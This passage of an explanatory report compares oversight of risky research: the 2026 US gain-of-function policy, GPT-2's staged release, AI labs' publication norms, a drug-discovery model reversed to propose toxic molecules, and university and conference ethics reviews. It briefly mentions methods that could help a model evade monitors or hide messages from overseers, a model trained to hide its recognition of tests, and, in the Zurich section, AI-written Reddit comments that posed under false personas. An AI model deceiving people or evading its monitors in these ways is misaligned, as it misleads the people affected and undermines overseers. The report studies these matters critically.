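Experiments can turn out differently from what researchers predicted in their attestations, so the policy requires them to keep checking their work. If a funded project that the board has not reviewed starts to look like potential DGOF, the researcher should stop, analyse the risks with the university committee and inform the agency. If it may have become DGOF, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

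This rule is stricter than the condition NIH placed on EcoHealth's hybrid viruses because it applies to all seven outcomes and sets a deadline. It is also vaguer, because it relies on a researcher recognising that a result could harm society, whereas the NIH condition depended on how fast a virus grew, which a laboratory can measure.

The board may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. If it audited 25%, somebody who made one false attestation a year for four years would have about a 68% chance of being audited at least once (1 − 0.75⁴). At 2%, the chance would be about 8%. The policy sets no minimum, so the deterrent depends on how many audits the government will pay for.

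A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal grants and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. An agency can treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole university. Recipients must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, a law against obtaining government money by deception, so a false attestation could also lead to a lawsuit.

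These penalties make sense for someone who deliberately hides a dangerous experiment. But they also apply to a failure to "recognize and report" an unexpected dangerous result, which an honest scientist could miss. A university that risks its federal funding over one laboratory's mistake will probably discourage borderline projects, including some that the board would have approved.

### What it asks of journals

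The policy asks much less of journals than of researchers, and journals face no penalty for ignoring its suggestions. It suggests that journals set up procedures for papers on potential DGOF, and that editors consider reviewing such papers more strictly than usual. If a journal asks authors to declare this kind of work, the authors must describe their precautions, any limits on sharing information that came with their funding, and the status of the university committee's review.

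Control over publication starts earlier, in the plan a researcher accepts as a condition of funding. The plan can require her to tell a publisher about the work before she submits a paper, and can limit what information she shares. Nobody had agreed to such terms before the H5N1 experiments began. Because these terms bind the researcher rather than the journal, they could also cover preprints, which the policy doesn't mention.

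### Computer work and private money

The policy doesn't prohibit *in silico* research (research done on a computer), even when scientists design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person on the government's security list. The ban applies once a proposal includes making the design in a laboratory. For example, a federally funded team could train an AI model to design altered viruses, but it couldn't use federal money to make a virus that met the DGOF definition.

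Even with the exemption, a biologist who trains such a model with federal money would probably have to attest that the project isn't DGOF, because the policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics.

One sensible reason to treat computer work differently is that a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and officials can check purchases of the necessary materials. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a White House policy of 5 November that requires recipients of federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and check the sequences they order. The responsibility falls on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI developers. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk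 life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory.

However, the exemption fits badly with the concern about information hazards, because a team could publish a dangerous design without building it and the policy would not prohibit the work. The White House science office will convene a group of officials from several agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology, but the policy gives the group no power to stop a project and no deadline for reporting.

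The policy does not cover fine-tuning runs that involve no biological agent. Park and colleagues' self-knowledge training was not life-sciences research, so neither the ban nor the attestation would apply, and even the monitoring group would have little reason to look at it. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is closer to the policy's subject because OpenAI trained the model in dangerous biology. But this was also computer work, so the ban wouldn't have covered it even if a federal agency had funded it.

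The exception for entities of concern depends on where the research takes place and who conducts it, not on where the software comes from. An American team that downloaded a Chinese open model and fine-tuned it on biology data would probably not trigger the exception.

The policy also doesn't bar privately funded research, even in a laboratory. A university that takes federal life-sciences money must report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF work to its main federal funder once a year. The government "strongly" encourages the university to prevent privately funded DGOF work but doesn't require it to. If an American university had made horsepox with a company's money, it might have had to report the project, perhaps only after finishing the work. A company with no federal money wouldn't have to report anything, although ignoring the government's advice could make it harder to win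 federal grants or contracts later. According to the policy, stopping all DGOF research would take new legislation.

The policy has these limits because its rules are conditions of federal funding. The $15 run on Qwen2.5 1.5B needed no grant, so such rules would have done little to restrict it even if the policy had covered AI.

### Fifteen papers out of 20,000

Godbold and colleagues offer some evidence about how much research a ban like this could affect. They searched a large database of biomedical papers for the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract, and narrowed the results with software and human readers:

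| Stage of the search | Papers |
|---|---|
| Used the phrase "gain of function" | 20,099 |
| Appeared to concern the dangerous kind | 145 |
| Reported experiments, not reviews or commentary | 86 |
| Reported experiments on something other than drug resistance | 39 |
| Met the criteria for the dangerous kind | 15 |

That is about one paper in 1,340. Almost three-quarters of the original papers were about mutations in human genes, for example in cancer, and mentioned no microbe, so "gain of function" is nearly useless as a label for dangerous research.

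The paper came out a month before the policy, so it used the older version of the seven outcomes. Its count also leaves out 47 experiments on drug resistance, even though resistance is one of those outcomes. In most of the 47, scientists studied how resistance had arisen in natural samples, but in five they produced or engineered it themselves. Including those five would raise the total to 20, which is still very small. Applying the condition about societal consequences strictly might lower the total.

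This does not show that dangerous experiments are equally rare in biology as a whole. Godbold and colleagues also collected 62 papers in which researchers moved a gene from one microbe into another species and gave the recipient an ability linked to disease. They judged that most of these met the definition of dangerous gain of function, yet only 12 used the phrase in the title or abstract. A search for the phrase finds thousands of harmless papers and misses most of the relevant ones.

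Some of the 62 papers raise a different problem. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis grows slowly and requires a high-security laboratory, so scientists often study its genes by putting them into a harmless relative that forms a visible colony in three days instead of three weeks. This can count as dangerous under the seven outcomes because the relative gains an ability, but it is usually safer than working with the tuberculosis bacterium itself. A rule for AI research that treated every gain in a worrying ability alike would create the same problem, because training that ability into a weak model is often the cautious choice.

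Reviewers may also disagree about what counts. Godbold and colleagues asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, to classify 22 virus studies. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, but split on the other seven. In one of the disputed studies, the researchers seem to have expected a gene from monkeypox to help a related virus suppress the immune system, but it didn't. Two specialists classified the study as not dangerous, and one classified it as dangerous.

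These studies looked borderline or dangerous from the start, so specialists would agree more often about ordinary proposals. But the board will spend most of its time on difficult cases like these. If experienced people disagree about a third of them after reading the published results, a researcher who has to decide before the experiment could easily give an answer that an auditor later rejects.

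### Reasons and objections

The government says it wanted to simplify the rules and restore public trust. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a web page named after the policy, ASPR describes the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones, and says it is not meant to impede basic or applied research. HHS, the federal health department, argued in a joint statement with other departments that taxpayers should not pay for research that could threaten lives and disrupt communities. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) described the ban as the first explicit prohibition of its kind and urged scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, including those outside the high-risk categories.

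The policy promises a clear standard, but few of the scientists who responded are convinced. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who criticised the ferret experiments, has long wanted stricter controls. Yet *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He supports the policy's general aim, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

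ASM (2026), a professional society formerly called the American Society for Microbiology, supports oversight in principle but considers the definitions too broad. It called the difference between DGOF and potential DGOF ambiguous, and warned that the resulting bans would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, welcomed the international rules as an effort to hold other countries to American standards, but said that at home the government should invest in safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research.

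Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, went further and told Reardon that she thought the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The text of the policy doesn't support such a broad claim about intent, since it explicitly allows work on vaccines and other medical products. She also pointed out that scientists often do an experiment because they can't predict what it will produce, which is better evidence about the policy's likely effects.

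The projects NIH has already paused make it plausible that the new policy will discourage research. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Others study antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly. NIH paused these projects under the 2025 order, before the new policy existed, and the board may eventually release many of them. But the pauses show how widely officials can apply a broad definition when they are worried about missing something.

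Part of this disagreement can be settled only by the guidance on how to apply the definitions. Worked examples would help more than another statement of principles. If agencies publish cases they consider banned, reviewable and harmless, researchers can compare their own projects with them, and critics can judge whether the limits are right.

### What agencies had issued by December 2026

The policy contains several deadlines, and news reports have sometimes treated one of them as the date when everything takes effect. The dates also depend on whether officials count from 20 July, when they approved the policy, or from 28 July, when they released it:

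| Time allowed | What is due | Counting from 20 July | Counting from 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | The federal review board | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| 120 days | Guidance to universities and other institutions; the list of entities of concern | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| 180 days | Each department's own guidance; university committees; new grant terms | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

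CIDRAP and Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) both gave mid-November as the starting date, which matches the 120-day deadline. NIH's notice to its researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), also mentions 120 days for guidance but omits the policy's 180-day limit.

By 5 December 2026, both earlier deadlines had passed with no public sign of the board's members, the list of entities or the guidance to institutions, although an agency may have issued something that attracted little attention. The Congressional Research Service briefing, updated on 16 November, still described implementation as ongoing and mentioned no agency guidance. The departments' own guidance was not due until January.

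In August, NIH (2026) proposed a new biosafety policy to replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA, which date from the years after Asilomar. The draft would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. It concerns laboratory safety in general and doesn't provide the missing guidance on how to apply the DGOF definition.

The delay matters most to researchers whose work has already stopped. The suspension NIH implemented through *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) remains in force until agencies issue their guidance and the board exists. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, confirms that flagged projects can't restart before then. Some of the tuberculosis and antibody projects could therefore enter 2027 before anyone has decided whether they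 are dangerous.

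## GPT-2 and the practice of withholding AI results

American rules on risky biology research mainly apply to people who take federal money. AI companies usually pay for their own research, so they decide for themselves which results to withhold. The best-documented case of this is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and did not release in full until November. OpenAI hoped other developers would learn from the delay, and several organisations have since written their own rules for withholding results.

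### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model could write a page of fairly coherent prose, though a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

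In its announcement, OpenAI called the plan an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that fewer organisations would reproduce it at first, that the field would use the time to discuss the risks, and that the episode would serve as a case study. It also promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

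In May OpenAI adopted a staged release of larger and larger versions, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains. The sizes below are OpenAI's corrected figures:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Released with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Text samples from all four sizes |
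| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release; model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the full model. Cornell University studied whether people believed its text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors could still identify the model's text after fine-tuning.

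In one of Cornell's groups, 72% of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had selected the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result shows what a person and the model can do together. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy, and it wrote propaganda for each. Through its own monitoring, OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances of misuse.

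OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported. By then other developers had released larger models. OpenAI said it completed the remaining stage anyway to give the field one full example of a staged release.

### Two attempts to copy the model

By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Students made two of the public attempts, which suggest different conclusions about whether withholding works.

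Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size with free computing from Google and up to €800 of his own money. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he said he would release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. An hour's conversation with OpenAI's researchers did not change his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, persuaded him to keep the model private. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy came to think that GPT-2 itself mattered less than whether researchers would respect each other's safety concerns when someone built something truly dangerous.

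The copy turned out to be poor. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it seems to be choosing between. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and Leahy's model had one of 109.47. Leahy wrote in *Addendum* that he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but that differences in the training set-up had made his model much worse. A forum commenter called his decision purely symbolic. Leahy thought the model might still save somebody computing time as a starting point for a better one.

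Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had more success. *OpenGPT-2* reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests, although neither student had worked on language models before. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. They released the model in August, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. They had tried and failed several times to contact OpenAI's researchers about missing details.

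The Brown team built on the code for Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Grover's developers had initially kept their largest model private, but their code and settings gave the students enough to work from. OpenAI probably slowed Leahy down by withholding details, since he had the hardware and still failed. But withholding them gave little protection once another group had published a working method. A fine-tuning recipe would be just as hard to contain, because withholding it only works while everyone else who knows a similar recipe also keeps quiet.

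### What the delay achieved

The delay probably prevented very little misuse. Clark (2024), who helped write the announcement as OpenAI's policy director, found in *Import AI 375* that every kind of misuse OpenAI had listed eventually happened, but mostly with much better models released far later. He also thought the effects had so far been less serious than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI could not have known this in February 2019, so its caution may still have been reasonable.

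The last stage of the delay was the hardest to justify. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version, released in August, scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. Anyone who wanted convincing fake news could therefore already get most of what the full model offered. OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Judging each model only by how much it adds to the one before can let a series of open models become dangerous in small steps, though GPT-2 was too weak for this to matter.

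OpenAI made better use of the time. The Cornell and Middlebury studies gave measurements where there had been only guesses, and work on detection showed that the problem was harder than it looked. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a useful system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1% come from a language model, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of text:

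| | 95% accuracy | 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written posts flagged | 9,500 | 9,990 |
| Human posts flagged by mistake | 49,500 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 84% | 9% |

Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on detecting generated text, because large language models were the best tools for identifying their own text. OpenAI had partly addressed this objection in May by publishing about 250,000 samples from each version, so researchers could train a detector without the model. But a propagandist could fine-tune GPT-2 until its text looked different from the samples, and only people with the weights could test for that.

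People disagreed at the time about whether OpenAI had set a useful precedent. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who thought that the staged release did little good because the work was so easy to replicate, but that other developers might now consider the option. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had already decided not to release a large version of GPT-2, and the start-up AI21 Labs had released only a small version of its own text generator.

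The practice didn't spread far. Clark suspects that the delay led people to build and release more copies than an ordinary release would have, because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Nobody can test that, but the Brown students subtitled their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". Keeping a model private between stages is also difficult. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022 and intended to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

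### Private rules for private results

After GPT-2, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI and other AI companies, tried to develop general guidance from the episode. It made six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and journals and conferences. It also described alternatives to immediate publication. In a timed release, for example, researchers announce in advance when they will publish, which gives others time to prepare and makes it harder to make a temporary delay permanent. In an evented release, they wait for an event, such as another group coming close to the same result.

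The Partnership recognised that researchers know their own field but seldom have training in risk assessment, and that they are tempted to avoid internal review if it is slow. It suggested a quick way of identifying low-risk work, and a pool of outside experts who would sign confidentiality agreements and advise on difficult cases. But it could only recommend these measures, and the organisations below chose their own approaches.

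In 2018, before GPT-2, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. Leahy, whom a MIRI researcher had persuaded to withhold his model, later co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and released open models, and then Conjecture, an AI safety company. EleutherAI kept some discoveries private, but secrets are hard to keep in a group that anyone can join. Conjecture planned a stricter policy. Leahy reasoned that nobody can take information back, so each release should be a deliberate choice.

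Anthropic makes this choice case by case. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described its own approach in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The four policies compare as follows:

| Organisation | Who decides | Test for release | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | MIRI | An explicit reason to publish | Only what MIRI publishes |
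| Conjecture | Conjecture, with planned advice from outside researchers | A case for publishing the particular result or model | Advisers can see the work they are asked about |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, with a formal review for difficult cases | Expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI capabilities | Published work, but not the reasons for withholding the rest |
| Apollo Research | Apollo Research | A convincing case for lowering the project's level of privacy | The general policy, but not individual decisions |

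The default matters most when nobody can estimate the risk. Suppose a researcher finds a low-cost way to improve a model's situational awareness and can't tell whether it would help anyone do harm. Under Apollo's rule, the method stays private until somebody makes a case for sharing it. Anthropic's rule has no such default, so the decision depends on how the reviewers weigh two guesses. Anthropic's test, as its staff have described it, also mainly concerns whether a method would speed up AI progress, so a method could pass and still help a model evade its monitors.

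Apollo's policy is the only one of the four that clearly applies before an experiment as well as before publication. Under it, Apollo runs an experiment only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, and will never actively train a model for "catastrophically dangerous behavior". That phrase leaves room for judgement, and would presumably allow a model like the one Donnelly and colleagues trained to hide its recognition of tests, since that model was poor at deception. Apollo is also seeking outside certification of its information security, but this would not show whether it was right to withhold a result.

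Under these arrangements, outsiders can find and complain about dangerous results that an organisation publishes, but they never learn when it withholds something harmless and useful. MIRI reported in 2020 that it had made limited progress on its favoured research, most of which it had kept private, so other researchers could not learn much from what had gone wrong. Conjecture had moved into commercial AI software by 2023, and outsiders had no way to count the results it had withheld under its policy. A yearly count of withheld results, similar to the annual report that the new American biology board must publish, would reveal very little and at least show how often an organisation uses its policy.

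### Three levels of disclosure

In 2025 an industry group made a more detailed attempt at deciding who should see what. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* draws on discussions among experts and the large AI developers that belong to the Forum. It concerns tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm, and sorts the information from such a test into three tiers:

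| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, main results and limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of threats, detailed methods, ways of enhancing the model |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

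Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it will not create a hazard. Test results can also change which tier a piece of information belongs in. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but not if the test found a serious weakness that attackers could exploit.

Fine-tuning belongs in the second tier because it is one way to enhance a model. The experts disagreed about this, and many thought developers should publish such details. As a compromise, a developer can tell the public roughly how much effort it spent and which general techniques it used. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss follows much the same pattern.

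Under these tiers, Park and colleagues would publish their self-prediction scores but share their code and settings only with selected researchers. Restricting access this way would be a lot of trouble for almost no benefit when the result is a model that can tell which trivia it knows. It would be sensible for a method that taught models to hide messages from overseers, because people who build detectors could study the method before everybody else had it.

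The tiers work less well when the weakness is in an open-weight model. The Forum suggests telling more people about a vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. With an open-weight model, waiting would only delay the risk unless users moved to a corrected version first.

The developer that ran the test also decides how to classify the results and whom to trust. Nobody checks its choices or penalises it for hiding an embarrassing result in the second tier. Some of the experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. That would be a useful rule, because such a claim can justify a release, and outsiders can't judge it without knowing how hard the developer tried to bring the ability out.

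### A drug-discovery model in reverse

Researchers outside the large AI companies face the same choices, often with no policy. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI to propose molecules that might become medicines. Its model normally penalises molecules it predicts will be toxic. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to a conference about the misuse of new technology. To prepare, the researchers reversed the penalty so that the model favoured toxicity. Within hours it had proposed thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons, but the researchers did not make any of them.

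In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues (2022) described the experiment as a warning to their field. Fabio Urbina told Scientific American that the process "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The example is alarming because the company needed no new skill or equipment for it.

No outside body had to approve the experiment. NIH supported the work, but the American dual-use rules of the time did not cover computer models that design chemicals, and the 2026 policy probably wouldn't have stopped the experiment either. The researchers decided which molecules and technical details to leave out of the paper. Only after the experiment was over did *Nature Machine Intelligence* send the paper to two reviewers, one of whom works on the ethics of AI.

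The researchers' choices seem defensible. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies that had given the problem little thought, and a real result was more persuasive than a hypothetical one. A would-be poisoner would still have to make the chemical, which is difficult and dangerous. But the experiment also created a list of possible weapons that somebody had to keep secure, and the paper drew attention to the idea. A reviewer who had seen the plan could have asked whether a smaller demonstration, or one with less dangerous chemicals, would have been enough.

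### Cheap copies, large companies and untested claims

Clark now doubts that withholding can work for long when costs fall so quickly. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes an actual run by Andrej Karpathy on one machine with eight graphics processors. These figures imply a 75- to 200-fold drop in cost in about five years.

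This is a strong argument against trying to control a model permanently, but a weaker one against a short delay. If the cost fell steadily, it halved every eight to ten months, so it halved only about once during OpenAI's staged release. A delay of a few months can be worthwhile if somebody has a particular defence to build in that time. The price of a $15 fine-tuning run is no obstacle even on the first day, so a delay can protect only the method. Leahy's failed copy suggests that missing details can hold up a capable person for a while.

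Another objection is that secrecy favours large companies. OpenAI chose which institutions could study the full GPT-2, and the Brown students could train their version only because Google paid for the computing. The Partnership on AI warned that a company might use responsible publication as an excuse to protect its intellectual property. The concern is fair, but companies can also gain from openness. In a 2022 email that Willison (2026) quotes from court documents, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3, which he thought would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. A company can have selfish reasons for either choice, so its motives are a poor guide to whether a particular result is dangerous.

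The objection that withheld claims cannot be tested is harder to answer. EFF, a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI in 2019 for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Clark now largely agrees. He says OpenAI should have run more experiments on the misuses it predicted, and notes that it ran none to support its warning about impersonation. The partnerships helped, because researchers at Cornell and Middlebury tested the full model and OpenAI published some of their findings. But OpenAI chose its partners, and those who want access to the next model have a reason not to be too critical.

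*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access, so that auditors wouldn't risk losing access by reporting bad results. Such a board would suit a company that plans to release a large model over several months. It would be less useful to a student who has just finished a $15 run and is wondering whether to post the code. The student needs a quick, confidential opinion, which the Partnership on AI's proposed pool of experts comes closer to providing.

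## Ethics review at universities and AI conferences

A student who fine-tunes an open model may already face two ethics reviews. Universities check some experiments before they begin, and the large AI conferences ask authors about possible harms before accepting a paper. Neither system was designed for small fine-tuning runs, and a run that strengthens a worrying ability can pass both without anyone examining how dangerous that ability is.

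### What a university board may consider

An institutional review board, or IRB, safeguards "the rights and welfare of human research subjects", in Dakota State University's definition. In the United States most boards work under the Common Rule, a set of regulations that eighteen federal agencies have adopted in identical wording, according to the *FAQ* on such research from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder. Before a study starts, the board checks whether participants will know what they are agreeing to and whether the risks to them are reasonable.

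First, though, someone has to decide whether the project involves human subjects. According to Lehigh University's *IRB Frequently Asked Questions*, researchers who interact with a person to obtain data are doing human-subjects research, even if the data aren't private, but those who only analyse data that are neither private nor identifiable don't need approval. Park and colleagues trained their models on public trivia questions and the models' own answers, so their project had no human subjects for an IRB to protect.

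Adding people to an experiment would involve the board, but it still wouldn't lead to a review of misuse. A board that reviews a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues has to consider whether the novices have consented and whether they might hurt themselves, but not whether the results would help a terrorist choose a model. The Common Rule tells boards to leave out the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they weigh risks. The regulation gives effects on public policy as its example, but the wording also seems to cover a stranger's misuse of a published method.

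This limit makes sense because a board that could reject any study whose findings might someday do harm would have enormous power over research, and its members mostly know about consent and privacy, not weapons or AI. But the limit also means that IRB approval, or an IRB's decision that it has no role, is no evidence that an experiment is safe for people outside the study. Two well-known computing studies went wrong even though they involved people.

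### Minnesota's flawed patches

In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether somebody could slip a security flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on a huge number of servers and phones. Anyone can propose a change to the kernel, called a patch, and developers known as maintainers check it before accepting it.

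In *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, Wu and Lu (2020) report that they found three minor bugs and wrote a small patch for each that would also have created a more serious flaw. They say they emailed the patches to the kernel developers from an account that didn't identify them. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch and supplied a correct one.

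University of Minnesota researchers did not ask Linux maintainers for permission before sending them bad patches as part of a study. They explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that maintainers who knew about the study would have watched for the patches. They also didn't consult the university's IRB, because they thought they were studying a process and not the people who carried it out.

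The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper. In November 2020 the researchers posted a summary on Twitter, and people objected that they had experimented on the maintainers. The conference's chairs then told the researchers to consult the institutional review board (IRB), according to the programme committee's account (IEEE S&P, 2021). The experiment was already over, and the board only had to decide whether it had been human-subjects research. The board decided that it had not, and so had no authority over the study. The conference kept the paper.

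The board's answer looks wrong by Lehigh's test, since the researchers had emailed people to see how they would respond. The board may have had too little information, as the programme committee later read the paperwork and concluded that the researchers had not described the experiment in enough detail. Even with the details, the committee's members could not agree whether the maintainers were human subjects in the strict sense. They did agree that the researchers had violated the autonomy of people affected by the study, and that there had been some risk of putting bugs into critical software.

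The affair escalated in April 2021, when a member of the same research group sent the kernel developers a faulty patch from a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, suspected another experiment. He told maintainers to reject patches from Minnesota addresses by default, prepared to reverse 190 earlier changes and set aside 68 more for checking by hand (Edge, *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, 2021). On 21 April, the computer science department suspended the research and promised to investigate how it had been approved (University of Minnesota, *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*, 2021). The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, asked the university to withdraw the paper. One of its executives wrote in a letter that "the Linux kernel developers are not test subjects" (quoted in TechRadar, *Linux Foundation demands action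 from university found meddling with kernel*).

Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper on 26 April, before the programme committee could vote on whether to retract it. Kernel developers had to re-examine 435 changes linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The three patches that started the dispute were each less than five lines long. Most of the re-examination resulted from lost trust, since the researchers said the other changes were unrelated to the experiment.

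The programme committee also decided that the study did not provide convincing evidence for the paper's main claims, although the conference's reviewers had originally rated the paper among the top 5% of submissions. The committee found that the researchers had sent five patches. One was unrelated to the paper and had been sent by accident. Another turned out to be valid, and the maintainers accepted it. The maintainers did not accept the other three, for various reasons that were not necessarily connected with the hidden flaws.

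The committee thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have produced equally good or better evidence with much less risk. Wu and Lu wrote that they should have agreed on the study with the community's leaders, who could have approved it without warning every maintainer. A reviewer could have suggested either option in July 2020, before the experiment began, but by November could only decide what to do with the paper.

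Both communities changed their rules. The Linux kernel's developers responded to the incident by writing *Researcher Guidelines*, according to the kernel's *Documentation/process*. The guidelines allow research on public code and messages, but require researchers to get the explicit agreement of any developer they want to experiment on. They also treat sending a patch as an interaction with a person, which settles for Linux a question that the IRB and the programme committee had found difficult.

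The security conference created an ethics committee that could reject a paper whatever its technical merit. It also added a box for reviewers to tick if they had ethical concerns, because one reviewer of the Minnesota paper had briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem and nobody had followed up. Papers with IRB approval are not exempt, because the organisers reasoned that an IRB may be completely unfamiliar with many issues in security research. The same is surely true of a model's ability to recognise a test.

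### Zurich's persuasion experiment

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich did see a controversial plan in advance. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, they posted comments there without disclosing that an AI had written them.

The researchers compared three kinds of AI-generated comment on Reddit. The first responded only to the user's post. The second also drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had guessed from the user's earlier posts. The third came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had already changed people's minds on the forum. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports the forum moderators' complaint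 that some of the accounts claimed to belong to people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed a broader project about using AI to reduce polarisation in political debate. A university spokeswoman told *The Washington Post* that the chatbot experiment was one of the project's four studies (Ho, 2025). The committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging". It recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

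This was sensible advice, but the committee had no power to enforce it. The researchers told neither the users nor the moderators beforehand, and later admitted that they had broken the forum's rule against AI-written comments. They argued that the topic was important enough to justify this, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. A member of the team had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted. But in the instructions to the model that guessed users' personal details, the researchers falsely wrote that the users had given informed consent.

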